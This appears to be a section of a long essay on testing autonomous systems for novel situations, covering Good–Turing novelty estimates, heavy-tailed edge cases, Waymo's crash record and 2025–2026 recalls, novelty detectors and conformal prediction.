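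Detecting a change did not guarantee a good response to it either. The agent's detection score was 48 per cent in the set where it won the fewest games, but only 32 per cent in a set where it won 82 per cent of them. Some changes probably made little difference to good play. Monopoly is very different from driving, but the spread between 29 and 94 per cent is a reason to distrust any single figure for performance under novelty.

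A system can also respond acceptably to a new situation without completing its task. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applies a SAIL-ON score to a simulated mission. An agent gets half a mark if it correctly detects the novelty and aborts. A similar score for a driverless taxi would give some credit for pulling over if there was a safe place to stop.

Testers can use software to generate new situations when they cannot think of enough themselves. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes a laptop-based tool that uses one language model to propose scenarios and a second, independent one to critique their realism. After each simulation, the tool either produces variations on a scenario that caused trouble or tries something different. A more systematic approach, *combinatorial coverage*, measures how many combinations of listed conditions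 the tests have included. *Challenges of Assured Autonomy* (Kuhn, 2024) lists it among recent approaches to testing autonomous systems.

Testing every combination of conditions is usually impractical, but thirty conditions, each present or absent, form only 435 pairs. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair in all four of its forms (both present, both absent, or either one alone). These tests may still miss an accident that requires three conditions at once.

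### Is a situation still new once it is in the test set?

A hidden test scenario is new to the system the first time it is used, provided the developers knew nothing about it. Once they have seen it, they can train on it, and a pass then shows that they have fixed that problem. Developers can also fit software to a hidden test using scores alone. A team that submits fifty versions and keeps the one with the best score has partly done this without seeing a scenario. Evaluators can limit this by retiring scenarios after one use and reporting only the first result.

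A second difficulty, which remains even if the scenarios are kept secret, is that somebody had to think of each one. Koopman (2018) makes this criticism of both closed courses and simulation in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. The scenarios evaluators invent may differ from the unexpected situations that occur in the world in ways that nobody notices, and premise 3 would then fail even if the system passed every test.

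One way to test how a self-driving car handles situations it has not met is to freeze its software on a certain date and replay anomalies that other fleets log afterwards. These are real events that the developers could not have used in training. Other road users in a recording cannot react to what the car does, but the replay is still closer to a real first encounter than most tests are.

### Will future surprises resemble past ones?

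Past surprises are some guide to future ones when both have the same sources. A city's surprises next year will come from much the same streets, weather and people as this year's, so if a car has coped with several hundred of them, there is some reason to expect it to cope with more. This is the best reply to the obvious objection to premise 3, that new situations are by definition unlike those on the list, so nobody can know what they will resemble. The reply is weaker when the company moves the car somewhere else, because the sources change.

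Engineers can partly allow for such a change if they have reason to think the new setting is no worse than the old. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car with a winter record in one city and ask how far that record supports its safety in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of all scenarios in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so the assessor in their example is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. The assessor also starts with 80 per cent confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000 in each season, and wants to show that its summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

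In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to about 90 per cent, and a longer winter record would add little. The benefit is modest even though the case is favourable, with the same car on the same roads in an easier season.

The 90 per cent figure also needs evidence. A count of difficult scenarios includes only those somebody has listed, and summer could bring fewer of these but more new ones, such as street festivals. Even for listed conditions, engineers can only infer the real mix from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a way to measure how closely a set of test scenarios matches real operation, and gives the result as a range to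 reflect this uncertainty.

### How often will something new turn up?

A log of past events can be used to estimate how often the next one will be of a type not yet seen. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of events in the log and f₁ is the number of types that occur in it exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 anomalies and 400 types appear only once, the chance that the next anomaly is of a new type is about 4 per cent.

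To see why, we can remove one anomaly at random from the log and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. The type will be missing if the anomaly is one of the 400 whose type occurred only once, so the chance of removing a new type is 4 per cent. The next anomaly should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets out the general version, which estimates the chance that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly k times, with k = 0 for unseen types.

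Software testers can use the same estimate when they feed a program randomly generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (2018) points out that the inverse of the estimate gives the expected wait for something new. For the fleet, that is 1/0.04, or 25 anomalies. If the fleet logs one anomaly every 1,000 miles, it should meet a new type about every 25,000 miles.

Earned autonomy needs this estimate, but it has several limits. It gives an unfamiliar kind of litter the same weight as a collapsed bridge, so it predicts how often new types of situation will appear but not how much harm they will do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), a study of how much of a system's working environment its data cover, offers a related measure that weights each type by its consequences. However, someone has to set those weights, which is impossible for a type no one has imagined.

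The estimate also depends on how analysts divide events into types. If each type includes an exact time and place, all 10,000 anomalies are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent, but it falls to zero if analysts put them all in one type. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 types by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. At each step, a larger share of the recordings fell into types with few examples.

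When Pal and colleagues divided the recordings still more finely, about 95 per cent belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They conclude that most valid conditions are effectively unseen in training, but the figure depends at least as much on how they divided the recordings as on the sensors. For a vehicle, a sensible rule is to give two events the same type only if they call for the same response, and to fix the types before counting so that a company can't lower its estimate by merging them.

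Clustered reports also distort the count. If fifty cars report the same flooded junction, the log has fifty entries for a type of event that happened once, and the estimate comes out too low unless analysts merge the reports. The log also omits any events the cars failed to notice.

### Heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman argues that the number of different kinds of surprise matters as much as how often surprises occur. In his 2018 example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its makers drive it for a billion miles, fixing whatever they find. How much this helps depends on whether the surprises are of a few kinds or of a great many, each extremely rare. The last row of the table applies the Good–Turing estimate to his figures.

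| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between appearances of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about ten times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost zero | About 99 per cent |

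If 100,000 kinds of rare situation can make a car fail, a billion miles of driving and a thousand successful repairs improve the car by 1 per cent. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed* because the rare kinds together make up a large part of the total. Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

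Koopman's figures are invented, and in 2018 he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of his slide on the real world. He is more certain in his later essay, where he writes that companies have realised, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. The last row of the table suggests that a company could tell from its log whether its surprises have a heavy tail, because the two logs look very different even though each contains about 1,000 surprises.

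A heavy tail matters less when the record is used as a forecast. If the car stays in the same city, the makers can expect it to keep meeting an unsafe surprise about once per million miles, whether there are 100,000 kinds of surprise or more. If that rate is already acceptable, they do not need to identify the kinds. The tail is a problem for a company that needs a much lower rate and hopes to reach it by fixing one kind at a time, or for one that moves the car to a city with a different tail.

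Defenders of earned autonomy can also reply that many kinds of surprise need the same response. A car that brakes for anything solid in its lane can deal with a mattress, a ladder or a sofa. This is a good reply for obstacles, but a weaker one for the new combinations of ordinary things that Koopman emphasises in the essay. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. But if a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined.

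### Acting for the right reasons

A car can perform well in every situation it has met for reasons that will not hold in the next one. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had trained it on data without rain or construction zones. Its results in fair weather away from roadworks could have been excellent without revealing the problem, since the people it detected there were not wearing yellow.

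Tate therefore proposes that testers examine how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it does. If a vehicle hits a tree, they should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not represent trees as impassable, planned the wrong path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. Testers would gather this evidence throughout development and use. Tate argues that the licensing body could then expect dependable behaviour even in untested situations, because the system consistently acts for the right reasons.

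This is the best available support for premise 3, because it relies on similarity between the decisions that situations require rather than between the situations themselves. If a car brakes because it has measured something solid in its path, the same reason applies to objects it has never seen, whereas a car that brakes because the scene looks like earlier ones where braking was correct may not brake for an unfamiliar one.

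It is hard to find out which of these a given car is doing. When a system lists the objects it detects, predicts where each will go and then plans a path, engineers can check every step against what was really there. They have much less to inspect when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Developers can test such a network with altered images, such as the same pedestrian in a yellow coat, but they can only test the changes they think of.

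## What does the record of driverless taxis show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, its term for miles with no human driver in the vehicle. That is enough to compare its cars with human drivers on most kinds of crash, and the cars do far better. But between September 2025 and November 2026, they also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes, sometimes after Waymo had deployed a fix.

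### Crashes per mile

Waymo reports on its safety impact web page that its cars have 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. The table gives the number of crashes behind such rates. The human column shows how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports.

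| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

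Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at intersections. The cars reduced front-to-rear collisions much less, and these make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear figure includes crashes in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind. The company doesn't publish who was at fault.

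### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires from every operator of automated vehicles. Operators must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. Human drivers often don't report their crashes, so comparing all crashes would make Waymo's cars look worse than they are. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are less likely to go unreported.

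For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who hit each other add one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a Waymo that hits a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if someone compared its rate with the number of crashes per million miles.

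Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. A district where the cars cover a fifth of their miles gets a fifth of the weight. Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

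Three serious crashes are few enough that chance matters. Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval, which contains every long-run average that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 crashes over this distance, an average that would give a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing three or more, to 8.8, which would give a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer. This is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent from the benchmark of 58. The human count adds little uncertainty because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

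The interval is much wider for a single city. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Average drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

### How much the benchmark could be wrong

A confidence interval allows for chance but not for a bad benchmark, and the benchmark involves several choices that a critic could dispute.

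The correction for unreported injuries is the easiest to check. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 to 74 per cent. The correction uses a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit these cities. The serious-injury comparison doesn't use this correction, but it depends heavily on San Francisco. The human rate there is 0.39 per million miles, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. The Bay Area supplies 30 per cent of Waymo's miles and more than half of the 58 expected crashes. If the Bay Area benchmark were double the true rate, the overall reduction would be 93 per cent instead of 95.

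The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo includes a crash in that category only after a police report confirms its severity. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as unknown. Another three serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90 per cent.

Another objection is that a Waymo often drives empty and never has a driver to injure. That must explain part of the difference in injuries, but it can't explain the equally large reduction in airbag deployments, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

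The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. It is the right benchmark for judging whether roads became safer when Waymo arrived, but a sober driver in a new car might reasonably want a stricter one. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. For newer cars, a partial comparison comes from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. It found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for human drivers of recent models.

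Waymo or its partners did most of this work, but the methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own, simpler analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. That analysis still relies on reports that the operators file.

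None of these objections is nearly strong enough to reverse the result. For Waymo to be no safer than the average driver, the serious-injury benchmark would have to be about 19 times too high, or more than six times too high if Waymo's true advantage were at the low end of the interval. On the surface streets of these cities, its cars almost certainly injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

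Waymo's figures pool data from every software version it has used. The company defends this by saying that smaller groups of miles would have less statistical power, and says it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Because the total covers several years, a fault introduced in a recent release would hardly show in it.

### Deaths

Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. But its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains three crashes. So at most three of its crashes on surface streets could have been fatal by June 2026, unless a fatal crash is among the cases without a police report.

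At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, American drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, Waymo would need 275 million miles to show that its cars do no worse, slightly more than they have driven. If all three were fatal, it would need about 711 million. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people rather than vehicles.

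Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to rule out a much higher rate of fatal crashes. Even if all three crashes were fatal, we could be 95 per cent confident that the cars have fewer than 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That limit is 2.6 times the national death rate, so it is only weakly reassuring.

The drop in serious injuries is better evidence, since most things that prevent a serious injury should also prevent a death. This assumes that severe crashes are about as likely to be fatal when a machine is driving as when a person is. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would not repeat the mistakes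 that kill people now, but a sample of human crashes does not include mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Closed freeway lanes

The crash comparison covers surface streets only, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles. Waymo did not carry the public on freeways without a driver until late 2025, although the Google project that became Waymo had cars driving on them under supervision by 2013. It took this long even though freeways seem easier to drive on than surface streets. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, a car on a freeway mostly has to keep to its lane and stay a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and it seldom meets pedestrians or complicated intersections.

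Waymo's robotaxis struggle on motorways partly because of speed, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. At 15 to 40 kilometres per hour, a car can usually escape a confusing situation by braking. At about 100 kilometres per hour, it needs much longer to stop, an error near a road worker is almost always fatal, and advice from a remote operator takes time to arrive.

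Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company had already carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year. Waymo had also tested over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

The first failures on record came five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced measures to improve its awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted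 freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found the causes.

Waymo says in the filing that in some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second is a fault of judgement, so better cameras would not have fixed it. A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month, with police in pursuit, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

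The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person inside to take over. Between 16 and 29 June they received software meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when one seemed likely. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one.

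According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Holt (2026) did not report the return until 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Clubic describes it as gradual, so the earlier date may refer to limited use. Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September.

The cars began entering closed lanes again in October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) takes its incident counts from the later recall filing, 26E086. At least eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which Clubic describes as an adjustment to where the cars could drive. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had marked as closed with cones.

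Two of the November incidents drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reports that three cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car began to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

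On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, an order it announced on 17 November. It called the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", because there are workers in them. According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

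On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 times this happened in October and November. At the end of November, Rivers reported that freeway trips were still suspended and that Waymo had no remedy beyond keeping its cars off freeways.

A second recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic at intersections. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that this recall came after a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished deploying its fix for the problem on 6 November.

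Waymo had foreseen roadworks, and its engineers had listed them, tested for them and, after April, worked on them specifically. But the details differ from site to site, and Koopman thinks the software fails on those details. Clubic reports that he told *The Verge* that since Waymo moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write, it has stumbled over subtleties such as a gap between two cones. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. His explanation fits the seven cars that drove between cones, but he is an outsider, and Waymo's filing does not mention the software's architecture.

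### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while children were still getting on or off the bus.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. The older part keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind a bus could calculate that it was in the way and move off. The behaviour had not appeared before that release. Because the fault did not yet exist, the cars' earlier record could not have warned of it, however many school buses they had correctly waited for.

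Waymo noticed the first illegal pass of a stopped school bus on 22 September, found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district alone had counted 20 illegal passes by 1 December, one of them after the fix. Schools in Atlanta knew of six. The difference suggests that some of the passes had another cause.

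The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. When reporters asked about the federal investigation, the company pointed to its low rate of injury crashes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

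Those two statements are compatible. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the review, and the fleet was growing. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply. The later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem. To tell whether the fix reduced it, and by how much, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after.

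### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow for such water without stopping.

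Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain that day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles. Waymo filed the restrictions as an interim remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once it had a final remedy. In May, with the new limits already in force, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

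The flood restrictions and the freeway change of 6 November both keep cars away from a hazard only if the company knows roughly where it will be. If a road crew closes a lane at short notice or a drain overflows in light rain, the hazard may be inside the permitted area, and the car has to deal with it using the same software as before.

### How a low average and a repeated failure fit together

The two freeway filings describe 24 entries into closed roadways, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. If every one had caused a serious injury, Waymo would have had 27 serious crashes by June 2026 instead of three. That would still be 53 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

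Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny share of all driving, so entries into them would have little effect on an average. In practice they don't affect the published comparison at all, because it leaves out freeways. Even on surface streets, the comparison counts only crashes, so a trip in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone counts as a safe trip.

Waymo makes the opposite inference on its safety page. It argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet many difficult situations, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled many of these badly. This argument is sound for common difficulties, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car or a driver who runs a red light. The cars meet these so often that handling them badly would noticeably raise the crash rate. But the low crash rate is no evidence of how the cars handle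 situations that are too rare to affect it or that seldom end in a crash.

We can't judge how well the cars handle closed lanes without knowing how many they encountered. If they encountered 240, they entered one in ten, which no regulator would accept, but if they encountered 24,000, they entered one in a thousand, and human drivers might do no better. Waymo's filing of 2 July doesn't include that number or the number of freeway miles driven, so the counts of entries can't show whether the June update made them rarer. Before deciding on its school bus recall, Waymo reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include the rate.

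The entries also came in clusters, as one would expect of cars that run much the same software. If the 11 in autumn include the three near Burlingame, as the dates suggest, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. The software probably failed on well under 24 separate layouts, but a single bad layout can still lead seven cars toward people working behind the cones in a day.

Waymo's overall safety record was a good reason to let it keep operating in Austin, where human drivers would have replaced many of its trips and probably injured more people. But it was a poor answer to the school district, which had asked about a few hours a day and one situation in which the cars were known to fail. A short pause during those hours would have given up little of the overall safety benefit. Waymo could not have made the same argument about its record on freeways, because it has published no comparison with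 human drivers there.

### What other operators' data can show

This kind of criticism is possible because Waymo publishes so much data. Outsiders can download its miles by city, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, and the human data behind the benchmark. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praises this openness on Waymo's page and hopes other companies will follow, which implies that they had not done so when he wrote.

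The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers. Both must report crashes of their automated vehicles to NHTSA, but a crash count is of little use without the number of miles driven. Ten injury crashes would be a much better record than Waymo's if they occurred over 100 million miles, but 2.7 times the human benchmark if they occurred over one million. Only driverless miles should count, because a safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused. The human benchmark should also come from the same area, since a crash rate from wide suburban roads in Phoenix would look excellent beside the human rate for San Francisco.

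NHTSA's reporting rules don't apply outside the United States, where the Chinese company Baidu runs most of its robotaxis. Ride totals can't replace crash reports for any operator. A million rides could mean two million miles or ten million, and a total doesn't show how many rides ended in a crash or how serious the crashes were.

Without mileage and incident details, nobody outside these companies can compare their cars with Waymo's or with human drivers, or check whether they too keep failing in one kind of situation. Missing data do not show that a fleet is dangerous, and neither does an open investigation. NHTSA opened one into Tesla's Cybercab a day after the vehicle's launch in Austin, when the car had hardly any record to examine.

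## Can a system recognise that a situation is new to it and respond safely?

The Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had detected the hazard but had no safe response to it. A car can also have an excellent emergency stop that never triggers because the car doesn't detect anything unusual. Engineers therefore work on alarms for unfamiliar input and, separately, on controls that keep a system safe even if no alarm goes off.

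### Measuring unfamiliarity

A learned classifier gives an answer to any input. If engineers train a network only to tell cars from lorries, it will label a cow as one or the other, often with high confidence. Its confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an input is new, and engineers have tried several other measures.

One sign that a situation is new is *disagreement among models*. Engineers train perhaps five networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to give the same answer where training examples are plentiful, but their answers can differ where examples are scarce. A wide spread of answers therefore suggests that the training data contained few similar examples. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, meaning that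 more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, such as that about the outcome of a fair coin toss, remains however much data one collects.

Models that share training data can agree on a wrong answer because they share a blind spot. Querying one model repeatedly with varied prompts takes fewer resources but has the same weakness. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) queried a language model 20 times per decision, and in some scenarios none of the answers was correct. In *CPNav*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried repeated queries on a simulated robot that searches unfamiliar homes for objects. The robot found the object in 74 per cent of searches, compared with 81 per cent when it followed the model's highest score.

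Another measure is *distance from the training data*. In his 2018 slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby suggests learning a compact description of all the training inputs and checking whether each new input falls inside it, but says he has no evidence that this works. Much depends on how engineers measure distance. Alves and colleagues point out that changing a few pixels can switch a classifier's answer from "stop sign" to "birdcage", although a person sees the same picture. The altered image is very close to a familiar one when distance is measured in pixels.

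*Reconstruction error* is the difference between an image and a network's copy of it. The network compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary road scenes, it should rebuild an ordinary road well and an overturned lorry badly, so a large error serves as an alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, recommend a similar check over time, in which the system predicts what its sensors will register next and treats a large error as a "surprise" that calls for slower, more careful processing.

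But a simple image may be easy to rebuild or predict even if it is unfamiliar. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of novel miles and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. If 1 mile in 100,000 is novel, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one over 100,000 miles. A taxi that pulled over at every alarm would stop needlessly about once every 100 miles. Rushby notes that false alarms are a danger as well as a nuisance.

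The hardest situations to recognise as new are those that look familiar but mean something different. On Interstate 280, a Waymo began to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. It needed to understand the officers' purpose, which a camera can't record. Patrol cars and slow traffic are both common sights, so all three measures could easily have stayed low.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that better-calibrated probabilities cannot identify a hazard that lies outside the possibilities a model represents. For example, if the software can explain a slow patrol car only as "on patrol" or "answering a call", refining the odds between those two will never show that the car is holding traffic back.

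### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's unreliable scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. Suppose a robot's language model gives several possible next actions scores between 0 and 1, and the robot's owner will accept an error rate of α = 10 per cent.

1. Engineers collect N past cases in which they know the right action. Here N is 99.
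2. They note the score that the model gave to the right action in each case and rank these scores from highest to lowest.
3. They take the score at rank k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.3.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.3.

The method works because the right action in the new case also has a score, although nobody knows which action that is. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the right action's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the top 90, which puts it at or above the threshold.

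This argument requires the 100 cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, but it makes no assumptions about the model. A bad model gives right actions low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger, but the sets still contain the right action 90 per cent of the time.

The 90 per cent is an average over all cases, so a conformal guarantee can hold even for a robot that fails every time it meets something new. If 1 case in 100 is novel and the set misses the right action in every one of those, the overall figure is still 90 per cent as long as the set contains the right action in 91 per cent of familiar cases.

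Under distribution shift, even the average guarantee can fail. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar utensils, where the right action scores below 0.3 in 40 per cent of cases. The set then contains the right action only 60 per cent of the time. If the only action left in the set is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking anyone, and the procedure does not detect that the guarantee no longer holds.

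Statisticians can correct for some shifts. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to give more weight to calibration cases that are more common in the new setting. But engineers have to know how much more common those cases are, and the method doesn't work for a situation with no counterpart in the calibration data, because there are no cases to reweight.

### Robots that ask for help

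Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four actions, and the system, called KnowNo, adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". If exactly one action passes the threshold set by conformal prediction, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person.

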